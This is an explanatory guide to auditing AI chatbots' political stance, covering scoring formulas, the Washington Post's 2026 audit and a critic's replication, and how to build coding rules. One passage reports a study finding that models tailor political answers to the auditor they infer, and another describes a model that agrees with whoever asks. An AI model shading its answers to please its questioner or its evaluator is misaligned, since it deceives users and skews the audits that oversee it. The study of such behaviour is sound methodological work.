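# How to make independent audits of AI models' political stance reliable and replicable

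## What is an audit of a model's political stance, and what can go wrong with it?

An audit of political stance tests a deployed AI model using only its inputs and outputs. The auditor asks the model political questions and works out what position, or stance, its answers take. An answer can also have a slant, meaning a tilt towards one side in emphasis, evidence or wording, without taking a position. Journalists, academics, think tanks and AI companies all run such audits. An audit is independent when someone other than the model's developer designs and runs it.

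Audit results often conflict, as they have for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2026 researchers at Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Weeks later a Washington Post audit found that every chatbot leaned left, including Grok, as Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reported. In late summer 2025 a sample of Americans had rated Grok the most left-slanted of the major models, according to Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, a newsletter essay by one of the researchers. xAI kept changing Grok over that period, so some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in the model. Some probably comes from how the audits measured slant,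 but the headlines don't show how much.

### From prompts to a score

A prompt is the exact text that an auditor sends to the model. The auditor can turn one question, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, into many prompts and send each one many times. Each answer is called a run. A coder then sorts the answers into categories, ideally by following a codebook, a set of written rules for sorting them. Finally, the auditor calculates the results from the sorted answers.

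Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, set out that arithmetic in full. They label political statements as left or right, ask models to respond, and code each response as agreeing (*A*), disagreeing (*D*), neutral (*N*) or unrelated. They drop the unrelated ones. For the statements on side *d*, and then for the model as a whole, they compute:

$$\text{Bias}_d = \frac{A - D}{A + D + N} \qquad\qquad \text{Score} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{right} - \text{Bias}_{left}}{2}$$

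The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model is given 40 right-wing statements and agrees with 10, disagrees with 20 and stays neutral on 10. Its bias on that side is (10 − 20) / 40, or −0.25. Of 40 left-wing statements, it agrees with 24, disagrees with 8 and stays neutral on 8, so its bias on that side is (24 − 8) / 40, or 0.40. The score is (−0.25 − 0.40) / 2, or −0.325, and the auditor reports that the model leans left.

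### Four common designs

In a fixed questionnaire, the auditor gives the model a political quiz and makes it pick from the listed answers. Auditors usually choose the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis and a social axis. They score the model's answers with the quiz's own key. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes another approach, in which auditors compare the model's answers to survey questions with those of human populations.

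Open questions let the model reply in its own words, as it would to an ordinary user. The answers are more realistic but much harder to categorize. Faulborn and colleagues collected 88,110 responses, mostly free text, and had to train a separate classifier to label them.

An auditor can give a model paired requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and one for an essay against them, and compare the answers. The model then never has to state a view of its own. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applies pairwise comparison to answers about international conflicts.

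In the fourth design, members of the public judge the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) drew on 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 topics. This design measures perceived slant, which readers can find even in a plain statement of fact.

### Reliability, validity and a warning from 2023

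Reliability means that repeating the measurement gives the same result. For example, coding is reliable if two coders separately read the same hundred answers and code them the same way. Validity means that the test measures what the auditor says it measures. The Political Compass Test includes the statement "Astrology accurately explains many things." A model might give the same reply to that statement every time, but the reply would reveal very little about its politics.

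A reproduction gets the same result from the same stored answers. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave two quizzes to seven chatbots and posted the responses online, so anyone can redo the scoring. A replication gets a consistent result from newly collected answers. Brookings attempted a near-replication of a 2024 analysis by the researcher David Rozado, using his exact prompt wording. It found that the mainstream chatbots were still left of centre when they answered, except that Grok had moved right on the Political Compass. A mismatch like Grok's is hard to interpret because the earlier result may have been wrong, or the developer may have changed the model.

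An audit can be reliable without being valid, as a past dispute over one paper showed. *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) reported "robust evidence" that ChatGPT favoured the Democrats in the US, Lula in Brazil and Labour in the UK. The researchers collected ChatGPT's answers to the 62 Political Compass statements 100 times, shuffling the statements in each round. They also had it answer as an average Democrat and as an average Republican, and checked which set of answers its default ones resembled. The work seemed careful, with far more runs than most audits use even now.

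Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University then put the same 62 statements to ChatGPT directly. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, on their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they reported that GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of them and answered only 5 outright. GPT-3.5, the free version at the time, declined 33 and answered 24. They traced the gap to the set-up:

- The paper had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use. (The authors' university, the University of East Anglia, described the tested system as version 3.5.)
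- The prompt demanded one of four levels of agreement and ruled out any explanation.
- It packed dozens of statements into one message, and for each it asked for the model's choice, then the average Democrat's, then the average Republican's.

Another critic, Colin Fraser, found that swapping the Democrat and the Republican in that sequence made the model's "own" opinions agree with Republicans most of the time.

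Repeating the test a hundred times can't fix this. Repetition averages out random variation between runs, but an artefact of the prompt's layout recurs in every round, and averaging only makes it look more reliable. The critics thought ChatGPT might express liberal views to users, but that the paper was little evidence either way. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues have since published a second study, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (2025), with data and code for replication. They still find political leanings, but the degree and direction depend on the theme.

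In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) offered the more radical hypothesis that a chatbot's political bias does not exist independently of a population of users. If so, only observation of real use can measure it, and none of the four designs would work. The hypothesis seems too strong for some purposes. A buyer may reasonably want to know how a model handles a stated set of prompts, and an audit can establish that. But outsiders don't know what millions of users ask, so an audit can't establish what those users see.

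### Tracing a score back to its errors

Go back to the imaginary model with a score of −0.325 and work backwards.

The analyst's choices can change an audit's result. If the analyst leaves the neutral answers out of the denominator, the same 80 answers give −0.417. Either formula is defensible, and someone who tries both can report whichever result makes the better story. Real audits involve many such choices. Faulborn and colleagues excluded every answer that their classifier coded with less than 0.9 confidence, which removed about a third of their data. Brookings kept the most frequent of three answers to each question and acknowledged that this hides inconsistency. Refusals are especially awkward because an auditor who discards them can make a model that nearly always declines look opinionated.

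A coder had to label ten particular answers "neutral" before any arithmetic could be done. Two members of Faulborn's team separately coded 264 answers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The team called this substantial, and it is, but both coders were co-authors using only four categories, and they still had disagreements to talk through. If only one of them had coded the answers, those disagreements would have gone unnoticed.

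Models generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can also produce different answers from one run to the next. In the Brookings test, the least consistent chatbot was Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, whose answers varied on 42.5% of 80 questions.

A model that receives a string of survey items may also fit its answers to the kind of person who would send them. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested this by adding short statements of who was asking, and found that the answers shifted much more for one political side than for the other. Part of the −0.325 could therefore reflect the model's guess about who was auditing it.

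Studies differ on how much wording affects an audit's results. Faulborn and colleagues put each statement in 30 versions and found that the variation significantly changed their bias measures. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave seven models three questionnaires with ten differently worded introductions. The wording explained under 2% of the variance in scores, while the choice of model explained over 90%. These findings can be reconciled. Sakhawat's team varied only the introductions, while Faulborn's reworded and reversed the statements, mostly let the models answer freely, and used older models. A share of variance also measures the effect of wording relative to the differences among the seven models, so wording can have little effect on their ranking and still determine whether a centrist model scores above or below zero.

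An audit's result also depends on which questions the auditor chose. In the Brookings test, Grok moved right on the Political Compass, but the audit's other quiz, from the Pew Research Center, classed it as an "establishment liberal". Sakhawat and colleagues found a deeper problem with the Compass. Its social axis, which supposedly runs from libertarian to authoritarian, gives consistent scores but measures something else. Across their models, scores on this axis had almost no correlation (0.03) with another questionnaire's measure of authority, but a correlation of 0.72 with that questionnaire's measure of cultural progressivism.

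In a home-made audit, one person might write twenty questions, send each once and judge the answers alone. The resulting score may well be right, but that person has measured almost none of these errors, so neither they nor their readers can tell how far off it might be. Academic audits have gaps too. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models in 14 languages, but leaves for future work a study in which human coders label answers blind, with their agreement reported and a preregistered codebook (one publicly recorded before the data are collected).

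### Why the scores matter now

The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* tells US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and that work as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Vendors may meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing, for instance, evaluations or the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model reads before the user's text.

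The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed with guidance in December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires contract terms on both principles and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Agencies that want more than the minimum documentation can ask a vendor for the methods and results of its bias tests. The memo gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of a method, but it sets no standard test or passing score. It lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

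As of late 2026, agencies are applying this unevenly. The General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing, introduced its own contract clause on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final text mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments, and asks instead for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. The government keeps the right to run automated checks for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. The law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, says formal rulemaking is still to come. The Pentagon took a firmer line in a memo of 20 October, which calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance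 on AI procurements*).

Developers have published their own bias scores. OpenAI and Anthropic both used their own models as graders, which Free Systems likens to students marking their own exams, and Brookings complained that OpenAI had given outsiders no way to reproduce its result. Independent audits can check these scores if the audits' own error is known. That error matters for the GSA clause, which gives contractors seven calendar days to report any material change that "materially increases" the bias of a model's outputs. Nobody can apply that rule without knowing how much a bias score varies when the model has not changed.

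## What happened when a one-reporter audit was repeated?

On 26 June 2026 the Washington Post published the audit, which found that every chatbot it tested leaned left. The newspaper released its code and analysis, and a critic used the same method to repeat the test on two of the six models, with much the same results. When the critic then changed the prompt and the choice of questions, most of the apparent bias disappeared.

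### How the Post ran its test

For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the Post took 30 questions from an academic study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, which also supplied the data for the Polarization Research Lab's dashboard. Many concerned familiar American disputes, such as the death penalty, single-payer healthcare, the electoral college and *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court case that loosened restrictions on corporate election spending. Others were odder, such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources.

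The Post sent the questions through the API, the programming interface that lets an auditor query a model without the consumer app. It used a five-sentence system prompt to tell the model to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level and to avoid mentioning the prompt, using the first person, or giving "the essay" a title. Westwood and Hall had used the same instructions but asked for longer answers.

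A reporter then read each answer for phrases that supported a left-leaning or right-leaning position, and labeled it by hand as left only, right only or both. With six models and 30 questions, there were 180 answers to label.

The Post did a fair amount of checking for a one-person audit. It asked each model every question five times to see whether the models were consistent. This produced 900 answers, too many for the reporter to label, so the Post used gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the shares of left and right arguments stayed "relatively stable".

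Mediaite listed the resulting shares, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gave the model versions:

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

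Each model gave 30 answers, so each answer counts for 3.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5's row therefore represents 24 left-only answers, one right-only answer and five that gave both sides.

Counts this small are easy to overinterpret. Schaul reports that Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than a right-leaning one, while the shares in the table give a ratio of 15 to 1. Neither ratio is reliable, because Arya gave only one right-only answer. The Decoder noted that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Elon Musk's public stance, and suggested that someone had deliberately intervened on that topic. Someone may have, but Grok gave ten right-only answers, and it is weak evidence of intervention that one of them matches Musk's opinion.

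### What the developers said

Google told the Post that it designs Gemini to give balanced responses and that it could not reproduce the one-sided ones. Only two responses were one-sided, so Google may simply have got different answers when it reran the prompts.

That explanation doesn't work for OpenAI, whose model gave 24 left-only answers. After the article came out, the company said that it could not replicate the findings. The critic later replicated them using the prompt that the Post had printed. OpenAI had probably tested under different conditions, perhaps in ChatGPT itself or without the word limit. Schaul's article doesn't give the company's settings, and without them readers can learn very little from its failure to replicate the findings.

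Anthropic's spokesperson instead disputed the test conditions, saying that they do not reflect how most people use its products and that Claude generally has more space for context when it discusses politics. SpaceX (now the owner of Grok), DeepSeek and Gab did not respond.

### The replication, step by step

The critic, who posted the code and raw data online, first checked the reporter's labels by having GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, sort the Post's answers into the same three categories. Its labels matched the reporter's on 178 of 180 answers. Even if the reporter had mislabeled both of the others and both came from GPT-5.5, correcting them would change GPT-5.5's left-only share by less than seven percentage points.

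The critic then collected new answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 using the Post's prompt, and the audit replicated. GPT-5.5's results were similar to the Post's. Claude's left-only share was 38.0%, compared with 43.3% in the Post, a difference of one or two questions out of 30.

After that the critic began to take the design apart. Each row below keeps the changes in the rows above it:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
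|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| The critic's repeat, same method | similar | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

In the last row, GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81.1% of its answers, and Claude did so in all of its answers. The GPT-5.5 result is almost the exact reverse of what the Post had reported.

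The reporter's own politics seem to have had little effect on the labels, since two different graders used the same three labels and nearly always agreed with the reporter. The choice of prompt and questions mattered far more. The Post made those choices before anyone had read an answer, and changing them lowered GPT-5.5's left-only share by 64 points. Having a second reporter code the same 180 answers would not have revealed this effect.

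The table doesn't show how much each choice mattered by itself, because the critic made the changes in only one order. For GPT-5.5, dropping the word limit lowered the share by 18 points, dropping the rest of the system prompt lowered it by another 28, and dropping the fringe questions lowered it by another 18. These three numbers could be quite different in another order. The critic also tested only two models, so this work doesn't show how Grok or DeepSeek would respond if allowed longer answers.

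### How can a system prompt with no politics in it matter so much?

The critic was also puzzled by this and ran an ablation, removing one part at a time to measure its effect. The length limit mattered most, which is unsurprising because a model limited to 30 words has less room for a second point of view. The ninth-grade reading level seemed the next most likely cause, because simple language might discourage hedging.

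But "Do not give the essay a title" appeared to matter more than the reading level. The critic's explanation is that the word "essay" prompts the model to write in that genre, and essays often argue for one side. Tests of the sentence without that word seemed to support this. However, the differences in both comparisons were within the margin of error, so this explanation is still a guess. The two remaining sentences, on the first person and on mentioning the prompt, had much smaller effects.

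If the guess is right, the Post copied the problem from the original study without noticing. Westwood and Hall wanted longer answers, which could at least be called essays, and asked members of the public whether the answers seemed slanted. The Post kept the instruction but cut the length to 30 words and counted which sides appeared instead. The instruction could distort that count even if it did no harm in the original study.

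The critic's broader hypothesis is that training leaves these models with a modest centre-left inclination, that they usually correct for it, and that tight instructions interfere with this correction. A more mundane possibility is that a longer answer has more room for a passing mention of the other side, which may be enough to change its label from "left only" to "both" even though the model's slant is the same.

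The critic and Anthropic both say that the Post's conditions were unrealistic, and they are probably right that few people ask for 30-word answers at a ninth-grade level. But a model without a system prompt isn't necessarily realistic either, because companies give their chatbots system instructions that a bare API call leaves out. So the 34.0% for GPT-5.5 comes from a different artificial setting, one that allows longer answers, and may not match what a ChatGPT user sees.

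### Which questions should count?

The critic produced the last row of the table by dropping some of the questions, without collecting new answers. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

There's a good argument for a rule like this. "Yes" counts as the right-wing answer to the question about military conquest, but most Republicans would say no. The critic makes the same complaint about questions on whether Russia is an ally, whether to ban labour unions and whether America needs authoritarianism. A model that rejects authoritarianism gets a "left only" label, even though nearly everybody rejects it. Such questions can't distinguish a biased model from a fair one, and a set with many of them will make any sensible model look left-wing.

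The critic doesn't mention choosing the rule before seeing the results, and the write-up presents it as the final step, after the other figures. The critic also doesn't explain why the threshold is 30% and not 20% or 40%, and was arguing a position, having accused the Post of feeding a false story about AI companies pushing radical leftism. These problems don't make the rule wrong, but the 15.8% deserves less trust than the 62.0% and the 34.0%, which didn't require deciding which questions to keep.

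The published shares are consistent with 150 answers per model at each earlier step (30 questions, five runs each) and 95 at the last, so the rule kept 19 questions and removed 11. On those totals, GPT-5.5 had 51 left-only answers out of 150 before the cut and 15 out of 95 after it, so the removed questions had supplied 36 of the 51. They had also supplied all 14 of Claude's left-only answers.

The same arithmetic shows that fringe questions can't explain the Post's own result for GPT-5.5. In the Post's test, the model gave left-only answers to 24 of 30 questions. Even if those 24 included all 11 questions the critic later removed, 13 of the other 19 answers, or 68%, would still be left-only. With the Post's prompt, GPT-5.5 was mostly one-sided even on questions that divide the parties. It endorsed replacing the electoral college with a popular vote, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting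 single-payer healthcare, and argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup.

A critic could have avoided much of the doubt by reporting the result at several thresholds, or by choosing the questions before running any of them. The rule would still depend on poll numbers for each question, which can change with the poll's wording and the year.

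What counts as left-wing also changes. The critic points out that Republicans used to proudly cite the evidence against tariffs, and that most conservatives accepted birthright citizenship until very recently. A model could give the same answers for years and appear to drift left because a party had moved. The labels are also American, since many conservatives in most English-speaking countries are comfortable with public healthcare. The Decoder objects to sorting answers into left and right, arguing that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. Excluding fringe questions only partly addresses this objection, because a position can contradict the evidence and still have the support of 30% of a party.

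### What can be said for the Post's design?

The best evidence in its favour is Google's Gemini, which gave both sides in 28 of 30 answers under the same 30-word limit and the same instruction about an essay. So 30 words are enough for two points of view. The limit forces a model to prioritise, and the models prioritised differently. The Post's table shows which of them will mention the other side when space is short.

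The comparison between models was also more stable than the percentages. GPT-5.5 had a higher left-only share than Claude in the Post's test and at every later step of the replication. An editor could have defended the claim "GPT-5.5 gives one-sided answers more often than Claude", but would have needed to state the test conditions to defend "ChatGPT gives only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time".

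The Post also deserves credit for printing its exact system prompt, naming the source of its questions and putting its code on GitHub. This allowed anyone who doubted the findings to rerun the test, and the critic's whole case depends on having been able to do so.

Gemini's score shows a weakness in the measure. Gemini was the only model to give an argument for military conquest, which The Decoder summarizes as a possible boost to the US economy. The Post's scheme counts that as balance, so the five other models, which made no case for conquest, scored lower on the question. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told the Post that "neutrality is only one of the values that we actually care about". Auditors can still measure balance, as long as readers understand that a high score isn't always good.

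### Answers that give both sides can still lean

Under the Post's labels, a model would score as perfectly balanced if it gave arguments for and against every policy but recommended the left-wing option each time. The critic saw this problem and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 score the answers again under stricter rules.

One of the new measures recorded whether an answer favored the left's arguments or failed to give the right's arguments substantive consideration, even if it mentioned both sides. On this measure, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some leftward preference, and 21.1% did not present right-leaning arguments substantively. Claude's leftward share was 29.5%, and all of those answers still gave the right's arguments serious consideration.

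The percentages are consistent with the same 95 answers as the last row of the replication table. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 15.8% of them and leaned left to some degree in 72.6%. If the 72.6% includes all 15 left-only answers, it also includes 54 of the 77 answers that gave both sides. This fits the more mundane explanation for the effect of the word limit. With more room, GPT-5.5 did mention the other side, but it still favoured the left most of the time.

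The critic worried that loaded questions might inflate this measure. One of the Post's questions was "Should the government decide what classes colleges teach or should academic freedom prevail?" Most conservatives would say they favour academic freedom, so an answer that defends it may look left-leaning when its overall position is centrist. The critic therefore also had the graders judge each answer's overall leaning, based on its evidence, framing, hedges, concessions and final recommendation. The graders rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% solidly left. They rated 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed and 15.8% centre-left.

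The critic's data still show a lean in both models, but a mild one instead of the extreme one-sidedness the Post found. The lean is frequent in GPT-5.5 and occasional in Claude. The critic acknowledges this in the write-up, but the claim that the Post's effect "disappeared completely" for Claude applies only to the left-only label.

How far to trust these finer scores depends on the graders. The critic reported several checks on the three basic labels:

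- GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 93.78% of Fable 5's initial judgments, and with all 95 once the fringe questions were out.
- Fable 5 agreed with only 84.89% of GPT-5.6 Sol's initial judgments. On the answers written without any system prompt, it agreed with 91.3%.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewing the disputed answers, sided with GPT-5.6 Sol on 90.2% of them. The critic read 20 of the disagreements, chosen at random, and sided with GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.
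- The critic also labelled 30 answers without seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, ten from each category, and agreed with it on all 30.

The write-up says that, for the stricter measures, the models scored each other and the critic reviewed a random subset, but it gives no agreement figures. These measures most need such figures, because two graders will find it harder to agree on whether an answer slightly prefers the left than on whether it contains a right-leaning argument.

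Most of the disagreements came from answers written without the word limit, where Fable 5 sometimes chose "both" for an answer that discussed right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. A 30-word answer rarely has room to raise an argument and then dismiss it, so the limit made answers easier to code consistently, which may partly explain the Post's 98% agreement. It also made them less like the answers people usually get. An auditor who lets the models write at normal length has to decide whether an argument raised only to be rebutted counts as a side presented, and the Post's three labels don't settle that.

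## What should a coder look for, and how is it written down?

The Post's labels recorded which sides an answer mentioned, while the critic's stricter graders judged which side it preferred. The two measures gave very different results for the same answers. Either could be called "political bias", so an auditor has to decide what to count before anyone reads an answer, and write the definition down precisely enough for a stranger to apply it the same way.

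### What "political bias" can mean

A model can state a position, cover only one side, help one side more than the other, use loaded words, or refuse to answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) breaks bias down into five "axes", which overlap with that list:

- User invalidation: the answer dismisses the user's political viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts. Putting the user's words in scare quotes is one example.
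- User escalation: the answer takes up the political stance in the prompt and amplifies it.
- Personal political expression: the model presents a political opinion as its own.
- Asymmetric coverage: the answer emphasises one perspective or omits others, although several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user didn't ask for just one.
- Political refusal: the model declines a political question without a valid reason under OpenAI's published rules for its models.

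Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. One model replies, "I think it should. Supporters say it would lift low incomes, though opponents worry that employers would cut jobs." This reply fails on personal political expression but passes on asymmetric coverage. Another model replies, "A higher minimum wage would lift low incomes, reduce staff turnover and cut spending on benefits." This reply fails on asymmetric coverage because it covers only one side, but passes on personal political expression because the model never claims an opinion. A third model replies, "I can't discuss politics", which passes on both but fails on refusal.

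OpenAI had a model grader score answers to about 500 prompts, which covered 100 topics with five political slants each. It then combined the scores on each axis into one score from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate objectivity. These scored above zero, so their score is a better baseline for a model than zero is.

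A combined score can also hide what a model is doing. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, describes three models that would all average 5 on a 0–10 scale of support for legal abortion. One refuses everybody, one gives everybody the same balanced answer, and one agrees with whoever is asking. (Auditors typically score a refusal at the midpoint.)

OpenAI's axes don't fully cover unequal help, which a coder can see only by comparing the answers to paired requests. A model might write a confident essay for one side and a heavily qualified one for the other, and each could look fine alone. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses Anthropic's grading criteria to measure this difference. A model grader rates how far each answer refuses and how much it hedges, and the researchers subtract the "pro" score from the "con" score. A positive gap means the con side got less help.

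Loaded wording needs its own rules, because a model can choose slanted words even when the user hasn't. *Poli-Bias* gives graders pairs of terms to watch for, such as "collateral damage" and "civilian casualties", or "incident" and "massacre". It treats uneven standards as a separate problem, for example when an answer cites specific articles of the Rome Statute for one country but only vague "international law" for the other.

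An answer's factual accuracy is a different matter from its neutrality. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the Forum AI test that found Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right. The test scored neutrality and accuracy separately. GPT-5.5's answers were free of false claims 91.1% of the time but passed on neutrality only 74.8% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.9% on accuracy and 82.2% on neutrality. An answer can also be biased and entirely true. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) labels a text "biased" based on which facts it selects, regardless of whether they are correct.

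### Building the codebook

Communication researchers have long coded newspapers and broadcasts in this way, and they call it content analysis. They don't always publish their rules. *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* (Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 956 articles in four psychology journals. Of the 200 that used human coders, only 36% supplied a coding manual, and 23% supplied one with enough detail.

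Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* that reliability should depend more on the written protocol than on the coders, because anyone who replicates the study will use different ones. For the same reason, they want at least one coder who didn't help write the protocol.

The auditor first defines the unit, the piece of text that receives one code. For most audits this is a whole answer, though coding unequal help requires a pair of answers. Smaller units are harder to define consistently. Coders counting arguments, for example, may disagree about whether "it would raise money and reduce inequality" contains one or two. Conry-Murray and colleagues recommend testing whether coders agree on where each unit begins and ends, separately from whether they agree on the codes.

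The categories should be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, so that every answer fits exactly one. The Post's three labels had no place for a refusal, or for an answer that explained a policy without arguing for or against it. OpenAI's axes are not mutually exclusive, because one answer can fail on several, so each axis should be treated as a separate yes-or-no variable.

Each category then needs a codebook entry. Card's university course page, *Finding Themes & Building Codebooks*, lists the parts of an entry as a name, a brief definition, a full definition, rules for what to include and exclude, and examples that do and don't fit. Borderline examples are the most useful because coders rarely disagree about the obvious ones. For a scale, the examples can mark the two ends. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives the grader a left-wing text and a right-wing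 text, and has it place each answer on a five-point scale between them.

Conry-Murray and colleagues warn that telling coders which category to use when they are unsure can raise agreement while making the codes less valid, because coders put answers in categories where they don't belong.

Auditors can build on existing coding variables and categories. *Standardisierte Inhaltsanalyse in der Kommunikationswissenschaft* (Oehmer-Pedrazzi, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), a handbook in German and English, links to a free database of coding variables that includes reliability figures. The Content Analysis Guidebook Online's *Human Coding Sample Materials* include the categories that political scientists use for party election programmes. Researchers wrote these for other kinds of text, so auditors will have to adapt them.

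The coders then pilot the draft by separately coding some answers, comparing the results, and revising the rules where they disagreed. The pilot should use answers that are not in the audit, because coders who have already discussed an answer will tend to agree on it later. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), from the same Forum AI team, reports that persistent disagreement often means that a definition is ambiguous or a scale's divisions are in the wrong places. When the team revised its rules for classifying the sources that models cite, agreement between experts rose from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

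After the pilot, the auditor freezes the codebook. Changing a rule halfway through would leave early and late answers coded under different rules, and an auditor who has seen some results might, even unintentionally, choose a rule that makes them look more striking. If a rule proves unworkable, the auditor discloses the change and recodes every answer.

### One entry in full

Suppose an audit asks, "Should the country introduce a wealth tax?" The auditor has a variable called "coverage" with four categories: one side only, other side rebutted, both sides, and no reasons given. The entry for the first might read:

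| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | One side only |
| Unit | The whole answer to one prompt |
| Brief definition | The answer gives reasons for one side and none for the other. |
| Full definition | Use this code if the answer gives at least one reason for or against the proposal, and no reason for the opposite position. A reason explains why somebody would hold the position. |
| Include | Answers that mention opponents but not their reasons. Answers that state no opinion but list only benefits or only costs. |
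| Exclude | Answers that give an opposing reason and then reject it: use "other side rebutted". Answers that give both sides a reason but unequal space: use "both sides". Answers without reasons, including refusals: use "no reasons given". |
| When to skip | The prompt asked for one side's case, or the auditor has listed the question as factual. |

Here are three invented answers, all of them borderline:

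1. "A wealth tax would fund public services and reduce inequality. Critics disagree, and the issue remains controversial." Code: one side only. The second sentence sounds balanced, but a reader who knew nothing about the subject still wouldn't know why anyone opposes the tax.
2. "A wealth tax would reduce inequality. Some people fear that the rich would move abroad, but that fear is exaggerated." Code: other side rebutted. The answer does give an opposing reason, then rejects it.
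3. "A wealth tax would raise money, reduce inequality and make the system fairer. However, private companies are hard to value." Code: both sides. The reasons are three to one, but this variable records only whether each side gets one. A separate variable should record which side the answer favours.

The Post's labels left open whether a rebutted argument counts as coverage. The "rebutted" category lets the auditor publish figures for both interpretations without recoding anything. Suppose 100 answers include 20 that present only one side, 15 that present the other side but rebut it, 50 that present both sides and 15 that give no reasons. Among the 85 answers that give reasons, the one-sided share is 23.5% if a rebutted argument counts as coverage and 41.2% if it doesn't.

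### Hard cases

Some disputes are about what the prompt asked for. A one-sided essay is a good response if the user requested one, but a failure if the user asked an open question. Wilde and colleagues therefore sort prompts into types, including factual, directed, loaded and normative, and apply different standards to each. For instance, a model should carry out a directed request faithfully but give a balanced answer to a normative one. Their full decision flowcharts are proprietary, so another team could use the idea but not repeat the coding.

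Expert consensus sometimes favours one party. If coders demand two sides on everything, they will penalise a model for leaving out weak evidence. Timoneda addressed this by registering targets in advance. The target was 10 out of 10 on climate change, for the view that warming is serious and human-caused, and 4 to 6 on abortion. Timoneda also had to decide what counted as the middle on Catalan independence, and ruled that "resolve it within the constitutional framework" leans towards staying in Spain, although many readers would call it neutral.

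An auditor can reduce the problem by separating factual questions from policy questions. Whether the climate is warming is a factual question and whether to tax carbon is a policy question, even if one party is more likely to accept the science and want the tax. For factual questions, the codebook should name the authority that coders must follow. Some readers will reject that authority, so it helps to report the results for factual questions separately.

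For "fringe" positions, which few people in either party hold, coders should record what the answer argues and rely on polling data for how popular the position is. The auditor still has to decide how much room an unpopular view deserves. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two encyclopedias, defines neutrality as requiring proportional treatment of significant viewpoints and no exaggeration of fringe ones. Under that definition, a model could leave out the case for authoritarianism without being scored lower.

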